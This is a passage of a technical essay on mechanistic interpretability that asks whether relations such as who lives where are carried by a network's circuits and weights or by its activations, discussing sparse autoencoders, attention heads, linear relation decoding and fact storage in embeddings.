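# Do Circuits Rather Than Activations Carry Relational Structure in Neural Networks?

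## Features, circuits and the binding problem

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a trained neural network does by describing the computations inside it. They look for features, the properties that a network's internal state represents at a given moment, and for circuits, the connections through which some features produce others. Critics object that a list of features leaves out how the features relate, so you couldn't tell from it who did what to whom. A common reply is that features are only a vocabulary and that circuits supply the relations. Whether this reply works depends heavily on the meanings of "feature" and "circuit", which researchers use in more than one way.

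### Activations, weights and features

A language model splits its input, the prompt, into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that keep one vector of numbers for each token position. An activation is that vector at one layer and one position, and it depends on the prompt. The weights, or parameters, are numbers that are set during training and stay the same for every prompt.

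Transformers have two main kinds of layer. Attention layers carry information from one position to another, while multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) work on each position separately. Both add their output to a running total at each position, which interpretability researchers call the residual stream.

A feature is a direction in the space of possible activations that researchers take to stand for one property, such as "Paris" or "is a city". Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, write the standard picture as

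x = Σ aᵢvᵢ

Here x is an activation of n numbers, each vᵢ is a unit vector in the direction of feature i, and the coefficient aᵢ is the strength of that feature. Most coefficients are zero for any given input. If the directions are nearly perpendicular, the inner product of x with vᵢ is approximately aᵢ, so one can read the features off the activation one at a time. The claim that networks store information in this additive way is called the linear representation hypothesis.

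The definition of a feature is less settled than the formula suggests. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three working definitions: any function of the input, any property that a human can interpret, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would devote a neuron of its own. They tentatively favoured the last. The formula is enough here because the problem with relations arises under any of these definitions.

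A network can store more features, m, than it has dimensions, n, which is called superposition. This is possible because, although only n directions can be exactly perpendicular in n dimensions, far more can be nearly perpendicular. Superposition causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, others look slightly active too. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to represent five features in two dimensions. When all the features were active most of the time, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was rarely active, it kept more than two, at angles to one another, because rare features are seldom active together and a nonlinear step can filter out small amounts of noise.

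Researchers usually separate overlapping features like these with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes it as a small two-layer network. The first layer turns an activation into a long row of coefficients, nearly all of them zero, and the second rebuilds the activation by adding up the matching directions from a large learned dictionary. The reconstruction is imperfect. In one test the paper cites, when researchers inserted an SAE with 16 million features into GPT-4, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

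Several researchers now doubt that a separate dictionary is necessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues found that MLP neurons make as sparse a set of features as SAEs do (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, 2026). Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled (*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, 2026), and Cammarata argues that the field misread its classic evidence for superposition (*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*). Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the neurons (*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, 2026). This dispute matters a good deal for how one finds features but much less for relations, because a list of active neurons, like a list of active SAE features,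 doesn't show how its items are related.

### What a sum leaves out

Adding vectors is a good way to represent a set. To describe a scene with a duck and a capybara, one can add a "duck" vector to a "capybara" vector, and the result is similar to both. But the sum doesn't depend on order, so, as Wattenberg and Viégas point out, a scene in which the duck sits on the capybara has the same sum as one in which the capybara sits on the duck.

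The same thing happens with a pair of sentences that will serve as the running example: "Alice lives in Paris, Bob lives in London" and its swapped version, "Alice lives in London, Bob lives in Paris". Suppose that each name, each city and the phrase "lives in" contributes one feature. The sum for the first sentence is

v(Alice) + v(Paris) + v(Bob) + v(London) + 2v(lives in)

and the sum for the swapped version has exactly the same terms. Nothing the network learned in training can settle the matter either, since Alice and Bob are strangers and only the prompt determines who lives where.

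Binding means recording which items belong together and in which role, as well as which items are present. The binding critique of feature lists is that they give only which features are active and how strongly. Two situations can contain the same features in different combinations, so a feature list cannot completely describe a state that distinguishes the two situations.

Avoiding the binding problem by adding a feature for each combination, such as "Alice lives in Paris" or "Alice lives in London", would take a million features for a thousand names and a thousand cities. Most of these combinations would never appear in the data used to train a dictionary. Separate features would also hide what the combinations have in common, because nothing would connect "Alice lives in Paris" with "Bob lives in Paris".

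The binding problem is much older than SAEs. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) traces a simple form of it to Frank Rosenblatt's work on early neural networks in 1961. The paper gives the example of a network with separate codes for colour and shape. Given a red apple and a green pear together, the network produces a combined code that fits a green apple and a red pear equally well. Neuroscientists call this the "superposition catastrophe", where "superposition" means only that the codes for two objects are overlaid, whether or not there are more features than dimensions. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn criticised neural networks more broadly on related grounds. Wattenberg and Viégas's 2024 survey restated the problem for feature-based interpretability, when SAEs had begun to produce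 long catalogues of features that were tempting to treat as explanations.

The critique applies only to a way of describing activations, and a network may well store pairings in its activations in a form that the description misses. Wattenberg and Viégas collect several candidates, including codes of the form Ax + By, where two different matrices mark the roles of x and y before the addition.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, put the distinction in terms of information. For a scene with several objects, they define a feature code F, which records which features are present anywhere in the scene, and an object code O, which records which combinations of features are present. Anyone who knows O can work out F, but not the other way round. The binding information in a representation Z, over and above what the features supply, is

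I(O; Z | F) = I(O; Z) − I(F; Z)

where I stands for mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Apply this to Alice and Bob, with the two versions equally likely. F is the same for both, so one bit of uncertainty about O remains after one has learned every feature, and a list that contains only F supplies none of it.

### Pooled lists and lists by position

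The list so far has been pooled, meaning that it covers the whole prompt at once. But a transformer keeps a separate activation for each token, and researchers normally apply an SAE to these one at a time, which gives a list by position. Unlike the pooled list, the list by position differs between the two sentences, because the fourth word is "Paris" in one and "London" in the other.

Huang and colleagues found a similar difference in vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and keep one activation per patch, plus a summary activation for the whole image. They trained small networks called probes to recover the object code from these activations. In scenes with several objects, the summary activation held less than half of the binding information, while the full set of patch activations held nearly all of it. The parallel is inexact because a summary activation is a vector rather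 than a feature list, and it did hold some binding information. Probes could recover most of that information only by multiplying parts of the activation together. Still, the result suggests that spreading a scene over many positions preserves a lot of binding information that a single summary loses.

But a list of features by position does not contain the relation. A reader can infer from "Paris" in fourth place that Alice lives there only by knowing English grammar; in "Paris is where Alice lives", the city comes first. If the features at "Paris" are merely "Paris" and "city", the network still has to combine word order with grammar to pair the city with Alice. The ambiguity can also return within a single position, because layers copy information between positions and the residual stream at one token often holds information about others. Once features for both people and both cities have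 reached one position, the list for that position is as ambiguous as a pooled one.

### How an attention head works

The components that carry information between positions are attention heads. Each attention layer contains several of them, working side by side, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, give the standard account of their mathematics. For a given position, which one can call the destination, a head does the following:

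1. It multiplies the activation at the destination by a weight matrix W_Q. The result is the query.
2. It multiplies the activation at the destination and at every earlier position by a second matrix, W_K. The results are the keys.
3. It takes the inner product of the query with each key. This gives each position a score, the query-key match.
4. It passes the scores through the softmax function, which exponentiates them and divides by their total, so that they become positive shares adding up to one.
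5. It multiplies the activation at each position by a third matrix, W_V, to get the values, and adds the values together in proportion to the shares. A last matrix, W_O, turns the sum into the output that the head adds to the residual stream at the destination.

Suppose the prompt about Alice and Bob continues with "Alice's city is", and a head whose destination is the last word gives "Paris" a score of 3, "London" a score of 1, and the other positions scores too low to matter. Softmax turns the scores for "Paris" and "London" into shares of about 0.88 and 0.12. The head then writes mostly Paris-related information at the last word, and the model is likely to answer "Paris".

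The attention head still moves a weighted sum, and the scores determine the selection. For the scores to select the right city, the activation at "Paris" must contain something that matches a query about Alice. If it contained only "Paris" and "city", and the head ignored position, "Paris" would get the same score in the swapped version and the model would give the same answer to both. So attention can use a pairing to fetch the correct city only if earlier layers have left some trace of the pairing for the query to match.

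Two matrix products summarise the head. The query-key (QK) circuit, W_QᵀW_K, determines where the head reads from, and the output-value (OV) circuit, W_O W_V, determines what effect the information has once moved.

### Three meanings of "circuit"

Elhage and colleagues use the word "circuit" here for products of weights. This agrees with the original usage in *Zoom In*, where Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) defined a circuit as a set of features and the weighted edges between them. In an image classifier, for example, they found features for wheels and windows feeding into a feature for cars. A circuit in this sense is part of the trained network whether or not the network is running, and its weights are the same for both sentences about Alice and Bob. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, therefore treat the weights as the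 natural starting point for describing a network independently of context. An SAE does not provide such a description by itself because, as Sharkey and colleagues stress, it decomposes the activations entering and leaving a mechanism, not the mechanism itself.

The attention pattern, by contrast, depends on the activations as well as the weights. It is the grid of shares that a head computes for each prompt, with an entry for each pair of positions. People often mean this pattern when they say that a circuit "connects" Alice to Paris. To show the difference, Elhage and colleagues imagine running a model that has only attention layers, saving all its attention patterns, and then running it again with those patterns held fixed. The second output is a linear function of the tokens, because the saved patterns already contain everything that made the routing depend on the input.

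Finally, "circuit" can mean a diagram that a researcher draws for one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) calls this diagram an attribution graph. Its nodes are mainly the features active on that prompt, along with the input tokens and the possible outputs. An arrow from one feature to another has a strength equal to the activity of the source feature times the weight of the path between them, so the graph mixes fixed weights with activations from a single run. The graph also describes the model only in part, because the method traces a simplified substitute for the model and prunes most of the nodes.

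Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention patterns, much as in the thought experiment, so that the arrows are additive. Their graphs therefore show what information moved from one position to another, but not why the model moved it. For Alice and Bob, such a graph could contain an arrow from "Paris" to the answer "Paris" but omit the query-key match that picked Paris over London. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) fills part of this gap by splitting each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the query position and one at the key position.

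## The argument that weights supply composition

The idea that circuits supply what a feature list lacks comes from work on image classifiers. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues claimed that features are the fundamental units of neural networks, that weights connect features to form circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They called these claims speculative and compared them to the biologist Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells from 1839, one of which turned out to be badly wrong. The reply to the binding critique needs only their first two claims.

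### Circuits that respond to arrangement

Most of the evidence in *Zoom In* comes from InceptionV1, a convolutional network, which applies the same small grids of weights across an image. Each weight in a grid belongs to a relative position, such as the top left, so a circuit can respond to the arrangement of features as well as their presence. For example, InceptionV1's car neuron responds to windows at the top of its grid and wheels at the bottom.

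A simplified neuron of this kind, with invented weights of 1 and −1, would be

car = max(0, window_top + wheel_bottom − window_bottom − wheel_top)

For an upright car, window_top and wheel_bottom are 1, the other two are 0, and the neuron's output is 2. For an upside-down car, the sum is −2, so the output is 0. A pooled list would contain one window and one wheel in both cases, but the weights explain why the network responds differently to the two cars.

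InceptionV1's circuit for dog heads is more elaborate. Over three layers, it has separate pathways for heads facing left and right. Each pathway inhibits the other, and neurons that respond to both directions appear only after that. Olah and colleagues point out that the network could have detected dog heads from eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement, and they were somewhat surprised that training had produced anything better.

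These circuits are the best evidence for the reply, but they also depend on the activations. A convolutional network keeps separate activations for separate locations, and the car neuron needs these to distinguish an upright car from an upside-down one. The weights determine whether the arrangement recorded in an image's activations counts as a car.

### Olah's program analogy

Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022) compares a trained network to a compiled program. The parameters correspond to the program's binary (the instructions the machine runs), the architecture to the processor, the activations to memory, and neurons or feature directions to variables.

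The analogy is appealing partly because it gives a reason to think people can understand networks at all. The space of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, so nobody could study a network's behaviour case by case. Programmers who reverse-engineer software avoid the same problem by reading the code, which is a finite description of what the program does on every input. A network's parameters are also a finite description of its behaviour.

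Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) and Olah (2023) didn't think weights were enough, although some of their remarks seem to put weights first. *Visualizing Weights* calls them "the fundamental thing you want to understand", and in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah told an audience that "the weights are the code". But in the same talk he showed a grid of weights that meant very little until he explained that it connected a neuron for dog heads to a neuron for dog heads with necks.

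In his 2022 essay, Olah argues that parameters and activations depend on each other for their meaning. He compares them to a line of code such as y = x + 5, which is meaningless unless one knows what x and y are, though what x and y mean ultimately depends on how the program uses them. Likewise, he writes, one can understand a parameter only by understanding the activations it connects. He also suggests that finding understandable variables is the central task of interpretability, so he seems not to think that the weights hold everything of interest.

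Voss and colleagues describe a case in which weights alone are misleading. To estimate how one neuron affects another two layers later, researchers often multiply the weights between them and ignore the nonlinear steps. Some neurons in InceptionV1 detect boundaries between fine and coarse texture, whichever side the fine texture is on. An earlier neuron for fine texture can excite or inhibit such a boundary detector, depending on the context. Multiplying the weights cancels out these two effects, so the earlier neuron seems to have no influence.

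Olah also accepts that activations can carry relations. In *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) considered a network with one neuron for each combination of shape and colour. A red circle with a blue square activates different neurons from a blue circle with a red square, so the activations show which colour goes with which shape. A later neuron could respond to black circles and white triangles, but not to black triangles or white circles, just by adding up its inputs. These are composed features, whereas factored features have separate neurons for each shape and each colour.

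### The argument step by step

Nobody seems to have set the reply out formally, but it goes roughly as follows:

1. A feature list gives the active features and their strengths, and leaves out the relations among them.
2. The weights determine how features at one layer combine to produce later features and, eventually, the output.
3. This combination can depend on arrangement, so the same features can have different effects in different arrangements.
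4. An account of features and circuits together therefore includes the relations that a feature list leaves out.
5. Interpretability researchers intend to explain networks with features and circuits together, and never meant a feature list to be a full explanation.
6. So the binding critique shows that feature lists are incomplete, but it does not show that this kind of explanation is.

Premise 1 concedes the critics' main point. Premise 2 is true of any neural network, and there is a practical reason to take it seriously even when binding is not at issue. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) asks whether one can predict the joint effect of several SAE features by adding up their separate effects. The method is to keep or remove subsets of the features active on a prompt, hold the rest of the activation fixed, and measure the response further on in the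 network. If R is the response with only the features in brackets kept, then for two features i and j the departure from simple addition is

R(i, j) − R(i) − R(j) + R(none)

The combined effect of two features can differ from the sum of their separate effects, because later computation can make features reinforce or suppress each other. A researcher who knew what every feature did alone could therefore still be wrong about what two of them do together.

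The car and dog circuits support premise 3, but step 4 uses "relations" for two different kinds. Windows are above wheels in nearly every car, so a network can learn this relation once and keep it in its weights. Alice, however, may live in Paris in one prompt but not in the next. The best evidence for the reply involves stable relations, but the critique is about relations that change with the prompt.

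### A modest version and a strong one

One can draw a modest or a strong conclusion from the argument. The modest conclusion is that a full explanation of a network needs both features and circuits, which leaves open whether the activations also contain pairings. The strong conclusion is that the relations are in the circuits and not in the activations, so a list of features describes the activations completely.

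The modest version is close to standard practice. Ameisen and colleagues describe their approach as having two steps, identifying features and then describing the circuits through which the features interact. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used SAEs to extract thousands of features from a small language model, and called this kind of decomposition "just the beginning" of the work and a basis for studying circuits. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) interprets features by comparing them with the model's weights, and concludes that this method and the usual one, which examines activations on particular prompts, each give half of the answer to the same question.

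No one appears to have defended the strong version in print, but only that version would support the claim that a list of features completely describes an activation. Someone who holds the modest version can agree with the critics that the list is incomplete and disagree only about how much that matters.

### What the program analogy supports

A program can store people's home cities in a table and look them up by name. The same code works whether Alice lives in Paris or London, because only the contents of memory differ. If memory held just the set {Alice, Bob, Paris, London}, no lookup code could work out who lives where. Real programs record these relations in memory using lists, trees and pointers (stored references to other memory locations). Wattenberg and Viégas remark that most programs contain data structures far more intricate than sets. So if activations are like memory, the analogy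 counts against the strong version.

The argument does support the modest claim. Computer memory is a long row of bytes. One cell counts as a name and the next as that person's home because the lookup code treats them that way. Another program could use the same bytes to record birthplaces. The equivalent in a network might be the role-marking code Ax + By, where the matrices A and B are in the weights and the vectors they produce are in the activations. Wattenberg and Viégas point out that if networks use such codes, knowing the matrices would help researchers make sense of the features that SAEs find.

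A program's binary can also contain data, such as a table of capital cities. The counterpart in a network is a stored fact learned in training, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and it is reasonable to look for that relation in the weights. In in-context binding, only the prompt gives the pairing, so by the same analogy the relation would be in the activations, which correspond to the program's memory.

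A defender of the strong version could count attention patterns as part of the circuit, since they change with the prompt. Olah said in his talk that attention heads create a new kind of basic unit for interpretability, so a wider notion of "circuit" might well make sense for transformers than for image classifiers. But attention patterns depend on the activations, so in the analogy they belong with memory. If "circuit" includes them, the claim that relations are in circuits no longer means that relations are in the weights.

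### Three tests for an answer

Whether features and circuits together answer the critique depends on what counts as an answer. Three requirements follow from the critique.

The swap test requires an account to distinguish two states that have the same features but different pairings, such as the two sentences about Alice and Bob. Adding the weights to a feature list cannot do this, because the weights are the same for both sentences, so the difference has to come from the activations. Making the features interact does not necessarily help either. According to *PolySAE* (2026), an ordinary SAE must either give "Starbucks" its own feature or represent it with "star" and "coffee" features, which cannot distinguish the company from the two ideas happening to occur together. *PolySAE* adds interaction terms to the part of the SAE that reconstructs the activation, so that the result depends on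 combinations of features as well as their sum. But these terms are calculated from the same coefficients. If both sentences have the same coefficients, the product of "Alice" and "Paris" is the same in both, and so is the product of "Alice" and "London".

Composed features can pass the swap test, but they do badly on a new-pairs test, which requires an account to cover pairings that never occurred in training. In an example from Wattenberg and Viégas, a dictionary might contain features for "inspiring" and "architecture" but lack one for "inspiring architecture" because the combination is too rare.

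SAE dictionaries can contain features for common combinations. In one dictionary, Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred features that respond mainly to the word "the", each in a different context, such as physics or mathematics. These could be an artefact of SAE training, which rewards having few features active at once and so favours one composed feature over two factored ones. But Bricken and colleagues suspect that the model does use composed features to some extent, because they allow sharper predictions. A composed feature can favour physics nouns in particular, whereas separate features for "the" and for physics could only add a boost for words that follow "the" to a boost for physics words. Under either explanation, a pair that was absent from the training data would not get its own feature.

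Circuits account for composition better than activations do. Transformers contain induction heads, which, as Olah describes them, search the earlier text for a previous case of what is happening now and copy what came next. If "Alice" came just before "Paris" earlier in a prompt, an induction head can raise the probability of "Paris" the next time "Alice" appears. The same weights can do this for names and cities that never appeared together in training. However, the head would do the same whether Alice lived in Paris, was born there or disliked it.

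A statement test therefore requires an account to state the relation, including which item has which role. Otherwise, a reader who sees a link between "Alice" and "Paris" will tend to fill in "lives in" without noticing. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), regards a similar gap as a major limitation of SAEs, which in his view suit concepts better than propositions. A network could not have a feature for every proposition, so "Australia" and "hot" must somehow combine into "Australia is hot". He suggests using SAEs to find the concepts and other probes to find which are bound together, though he thinks much work remains.

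The car circuit passes the statement test unusually easily because its grid of weights has a top and a bottom. Anyone who knows which features the circuit connects can read "windows above wheels" from the grid. A language model's weights have no such ready-made axis for "lives in", so researchers would first have to find out what in the computation corresponds to that relation.

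## What fixed weights can and cannot record

The strong version of the reply is that relations are in the circuits and not in the activations. This claim needs to be checked separately for stored facts and for in-context binding, because they depend on different kinds of memory. *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026) calls the first kind parametric memory, the knowledge in the weights, and the second activation memory, the state a model builds up as it reads. In a transformer, activation memory consists of the keys and values kept for earlier tokens.

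The two kinds of memory don't correspond to two sets of components. Yu and colleagues found in 2023 that when a prompt contradicts something the model learned in training, some attention heads promote the learned answer and others promote the prompt's answer. But *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites later work by Li and colleagues in which these "memory heads" and "context heads" could switch roles when the degree of conflict changed slightly.

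### Why swapped prompts need different activations

Add the words "Alice's city is" to both versions of the sentence about Alice and Bob, and suppose that a model answers "Paris" to the first and "London" to the second. Pick any layer, and let h be the whole set of activations there, one vector for each token position. Everything the network does afterwards depends only on h and the weights W, so

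y = G(h; W)

where y is the set of probabilities for the next token and G is the computation in the remaining layers. G and W are the same for both prompts. If h were the same too, then y would be the same and the model would give one answer to both. The answers differ, so h must differ. The argument works for any layer, so the activations must differ at every layer, starting with the embeddings (the vectors that the model looks up for each token before the first layer).

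At the embeddings it is easy to see where the difference lies. If each word and punctuation mark is one token, the prompts line up like this:

| Positions | First version | Swapped version |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Alice lives in | Alice lives in |
| 4 | Paris | London |
| 5–8 | , Bob lives in | , Bob lives in |
| 9 | London | Paris |
| 10 onwards | . Alice's city is | . Alice's city is |

The pooled lists for the two columns are identical, but the lists by position differ at positions 4 and 9. Some models also add a vector for each position, but the pooled lists would still be identical, because "position 4" and "position 9" are active in both versions.

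One can also calculate how much information the activations must hold. If a prompt assigns each of n people a different one of n cities, there are n! possible pairings. A model that can answer correctly about any of the people must therefore store log₂(n!) bits, or about 22 bits for ten people. Reading a prompt doesn't change the weights, so these bits must be in the keys and values the model stored while reading.

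The strong version therefore fails for in-context binding, even if an attention pattern counts as a temporary weight matrix. A head computes the pattern from h and the fixed weights W, so the pattern can differ only if h differs.

### What the proof leaves open

The proof is about all positions taken together, and it doesn't imply that the vector at any particular position differs. Attention in these models covers only the current and earlier positions, so the activations at the first three positions are the same in both versions at every layer. The vector at the first "Alice" cannot contain her city, because the city comes later. The difference could be at "Paris", at the end of the prompt, or spread over several positions.

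The last layer is the only one where the proof singles out one vector. The next token depends on that layer's activation at the final position, so that activation must differ. But it only has to contain the answer, "Paris" or "London", and could have lost all information about Bob.

Two activations can also differ without encoding a pairing. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different prompts lead to different activations at the last token, and that training preserves this property. So the two versions would leave different activations even in a model that answered "Paris" every time. Binding requires that later layers can use the difference to fetch the right city. A network might do this in several ways. For instance, *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* describes a small model that writes an "address" for the person and relation alongside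 a separate "payload" for the city.

The difference also doesn't have to appear in any single SAE feature. The pairing could be in the part of the activations that the dictionary misses, or in a pattern of coefficients across many positions, with no one feature that means "Alice lives in Paris".

For the same reason, the proof counts more strongly against pooled lists than against lists by position. At the embeddings, a list by position is complete, since it gives every token in its place and anyone could reconstruct the prompt from it. It still fails the statement test because it doesn't state who lives where.

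### Stored facts as a lookup table

The strong version does better with stored facts, where we can reverse the argument by keeping the prompt fixed and changing the weights. If we train one copy of a model on text that calls Paris the capital of France and another on text that calls Lyon the capital, the two copies give different answers to the same prompt. Since the prompt is the same, the difference must come from the weights.

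One way for weights to store such a fact is an associative memory. Let u(France) and u(Japan) be the vectors for two countries and v(Paris) and v(Tokyo) the vectors for their capitals. A matrix can store both pairs as

M = v(Paris)u(France)ᵀ + v(Tokyo)u(Japan)ᵀ

Multiplying M by u(France) gives v(Paris) times the inner product of u(France) with itself, plus v(Tokyo) times the inner product of u(Japan) with u(France). If the country vectors have length one and are nearly perpendicular, the first inner product is 1 and the second is close to 0, so the result is approximately v(Paris). The vector for France can be random and contains no information about Paris, so the pairing exists only in M.

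In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) treat both attention and MLP weights as memories of this kind, and prove that a one-layer transformer with fixed random embeddings can store a number of facts proportional to its parameter count. If real models worked this way, the strong version would be right about stored facts, at least in the layers before the lookup, after which "Paris" is also in the activations.

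### Decoding a relation with a matrix

Evidence from larger models suggests that facts enter the activations quite early. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, studied what happens between the subject of a sentence and the model's answer. In "Miles Davis plays the", let s be the activation at the end of "Miles Davis" in a middle layer, and let o be the final activation, from which the model predicts "trumpet". Many layers of nonlinear computation separate the two. The researchers asked whether a much simpler formula could replace them:

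o ≈ As + b

The matrix A and the vector b are the same for every subject of a given relation. To find A, the researchers measured how small changes in s change o and averaged the results over eight examples. They then scaled A up by a constant, because the raw average underestimated the size of the effect. A therefore summarises what many layers do when the prompt asks about a particular relation, and is not one of the model's own weight matrices.

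"Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models" tested 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. For 48% of the relations, the linear formula gave the same answer as the model for most subjects. It did much worse when applied to the subject's embedding instead of a middle-layer activation, which suggests that the early layers add facts about the subject. Inverting the formula's matrix also showed how to change the subject's activation so that the model would answer "guitar" instead of "trumpet". But linear methods failed on some relations. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, yet no linear method agreed with it more than 6% of the time.

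In another experiment, the researchers gave GPT-J prompts that contradicted facts it had stored. For example, they would state twice that the capital of England is Oslo, and then begin the same sentence a third time. Over 11,891 prompts like this, GPT-J ranked the true answer first only 2% of the time. The linear formula, applied to the activation at the last mention of the subject, ranked it first 54% of the time. The activations often contained the stored fact even though the model's answer came from the prompt.

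Later work makes it doubtful that A is the relation itself, a single operation that turns any country into its capital. McCoy, Webb and Leshinskaya (2025), in *Non-linear relational composition in large language models*, found that GPT-J's relations carry over better between entities with similar meanings, so the operation depends partly on what it is applied to. They had presented this result in 2024 as *Relational composition during attribute retrieval in GPT is not purely linear*. They also found that facts the model retrieved more accurately generalised better. Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, used a different method on two newer models and found that linearity also varied with the model, the layer and the wording of the question.

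The matrices are not very specific to their relations either. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied the formula for each relation to the subjects of every other relation. The formulas for the gender associated with an occupation, a university degree and a personal characteristic were interchangeable, with around 65% accuracy whichever one was used. Various relations whose answers are countries also shared a general "country" formula. A shared structure with under a million numbers could replace 47 matrices with about 788 million in total, and accuracy went up. Christ and colleagues conclude that the formulas mostly extract broad properties of the subject. So even a formula that gives the right answers may fail the statement test, because "is in France" and "was born in France" can come out of the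 same matrix.

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, investigated why the formula works for only some relations. It matched OLMo-3-7B's answer 87.5% of the time for countries' capitals but 7.5% of the time for people's fathers. They tried to predict such differences without using the relation. For each subject, they took a prompt such as "France is known for" and used a linear approximation, based on other subjects of the same type, to rank words by how likely the activation at "France" made them. Then they checked how high the model's answer to the real question, such as the capital, ranked. Across 28 relations, the correlation between this score and the formula's accuracy was 0.74. In six other models, it was between 0.43 and 0.69.

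This suggests that a relation is easy to decode when the answer is already prominent in the subject's activation. But the evidence is correlational, and the score predicted poorly for relations that have very few possible answers or a different answer for nearly every subject.

Rohweder and colleagues also combined parts of two formulas. For 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, they added As from the "largest city" formula to b from the "capital" formula. The sum gave the capital in 12 cases, as many as the unmixed "capital" formula, while b alone gave none. So in this case b determined the relation, and As supplied information about the country that could serve either relation. The reverse mixture did somewhat worse, giving the largest city in 8 cases against 12. The samples are small, but it looks as if the relation can be represented by one more vector in a sum.

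### Facts stored in embeddings

In the associative account, the country vectors are arbitrary and the matrix stores all the relational information. But *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) found that networks often learn embeddings that reflect relationships among all the entities in the training data, including entities that never appeared together. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) then worked out how networks could store facts this way.

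In their setting there are N subjects and R relations, and each relation matches every subject with a different answer. Their first theorem says that a one-layer transformer can get every fact right with embeddings of only

d = 6R log(N) + 1

dimensions and an MLP whose width also grows in proportion to R log(N). Because of the logarithm, doubling the number of subjects adds only a fixed number of dimensions.

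The proof constructs such a network. It divides each subject's embedding into R blocks and puts the answer for one relation in each. France might have "Paris" in its capital block, "French" in its language block and "euro" in its currency block. The MLP only has to select the block that the question asks for. A simplified neuron for this job is

max(0, x + r − 1)

where x is a number between 0 and 1 from the capital block, and r is 1 if the question is about capitals and 0 otherwise. When r is 1 the neuron outputs x, and when r is 0 it outputs 0. The same neuron works for France, Japan or any other country, and no capital is written into its weights.

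To see whether training produces anything similar, Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects. Networks with 128 or more dimensions memorised all the facts, even with 16 relations. When the researchers froze the embeddings at random values, so that the other weights had to store the facts, memorising 16 relations required at least 512 dimensions. They could recover each answer from the learned embeddings using one matrix per relation, but not from the random embeddings.

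The best evidence about the MLP comes from testing it on new facts. The researchers froze a trained network, invented a completely new set of random facts, and calculated embeddings to encode them in the same format. The old MLP answered many questions about the new facts correctly with no further training, which a lookup table of the old facts could not have done.

The networks' mistakes are consistent with this. When the embeddings were slightly too small for all the facts, at 24 to 48 dimensions, about 80% of the errors were correct answers to a different question about the same subject, as if a network asked for France's capital had given its language. By chance, 0.37% of errors would be of this kind. Networks with frozen embeddings made such errors much less often at similar accuracy.

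In these small networks, then, the strong version is wrong even about stored facts. The pairing of France with Paris is in the embedding of "France". The numbers in that embedding are weights, since training fixes them, but the network copies them directly into its first activations, so the fact is in both the weights and the activations.

A feature list could describe such embeddings quite well. With 16 relations and 4,096 possible answers, one could define 65,536 composed features, such as "capital: Paris", each representing a relation together with its answer. Each subject would have 16 of them active. But this works only for facts that training has put into the table; the embedding of "Alice", for example, is the same whichever city the prompt assigns to her.

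Storing chains of relations in advance also takes a lot of space. For a question such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?", the embedding would need a place for every sequence of relations, and 16 relations give 65,536 sequences of four. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a network needs either very large embeddings or a very wide MLP to answer such questions in one pass. A network that writes out each intermediate person needs neither, because it can look up that person's embedding before the next step.

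It is less clear how far this applies to full-sized models. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes on five pretrained models and found that the probes could read facts about a subject from its activation. On a benchmark drawn from Wikipedia and Wikidata, the probes ranked the correct answer first for 53–55% of facts in the three models tested, while always guessing the most common answer would have scored 14–18%. But the facts were much easier to read in the middle and later layers than in the embeddings, and the researchers didn't test whether the models use them in this form. Rohweder and colleagues suggest that both accounts may be right, but about different stages. Early layers could look facts up as an associative memory does and add them to the subject's activation, and later layers could select from the result.

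### Relations as features

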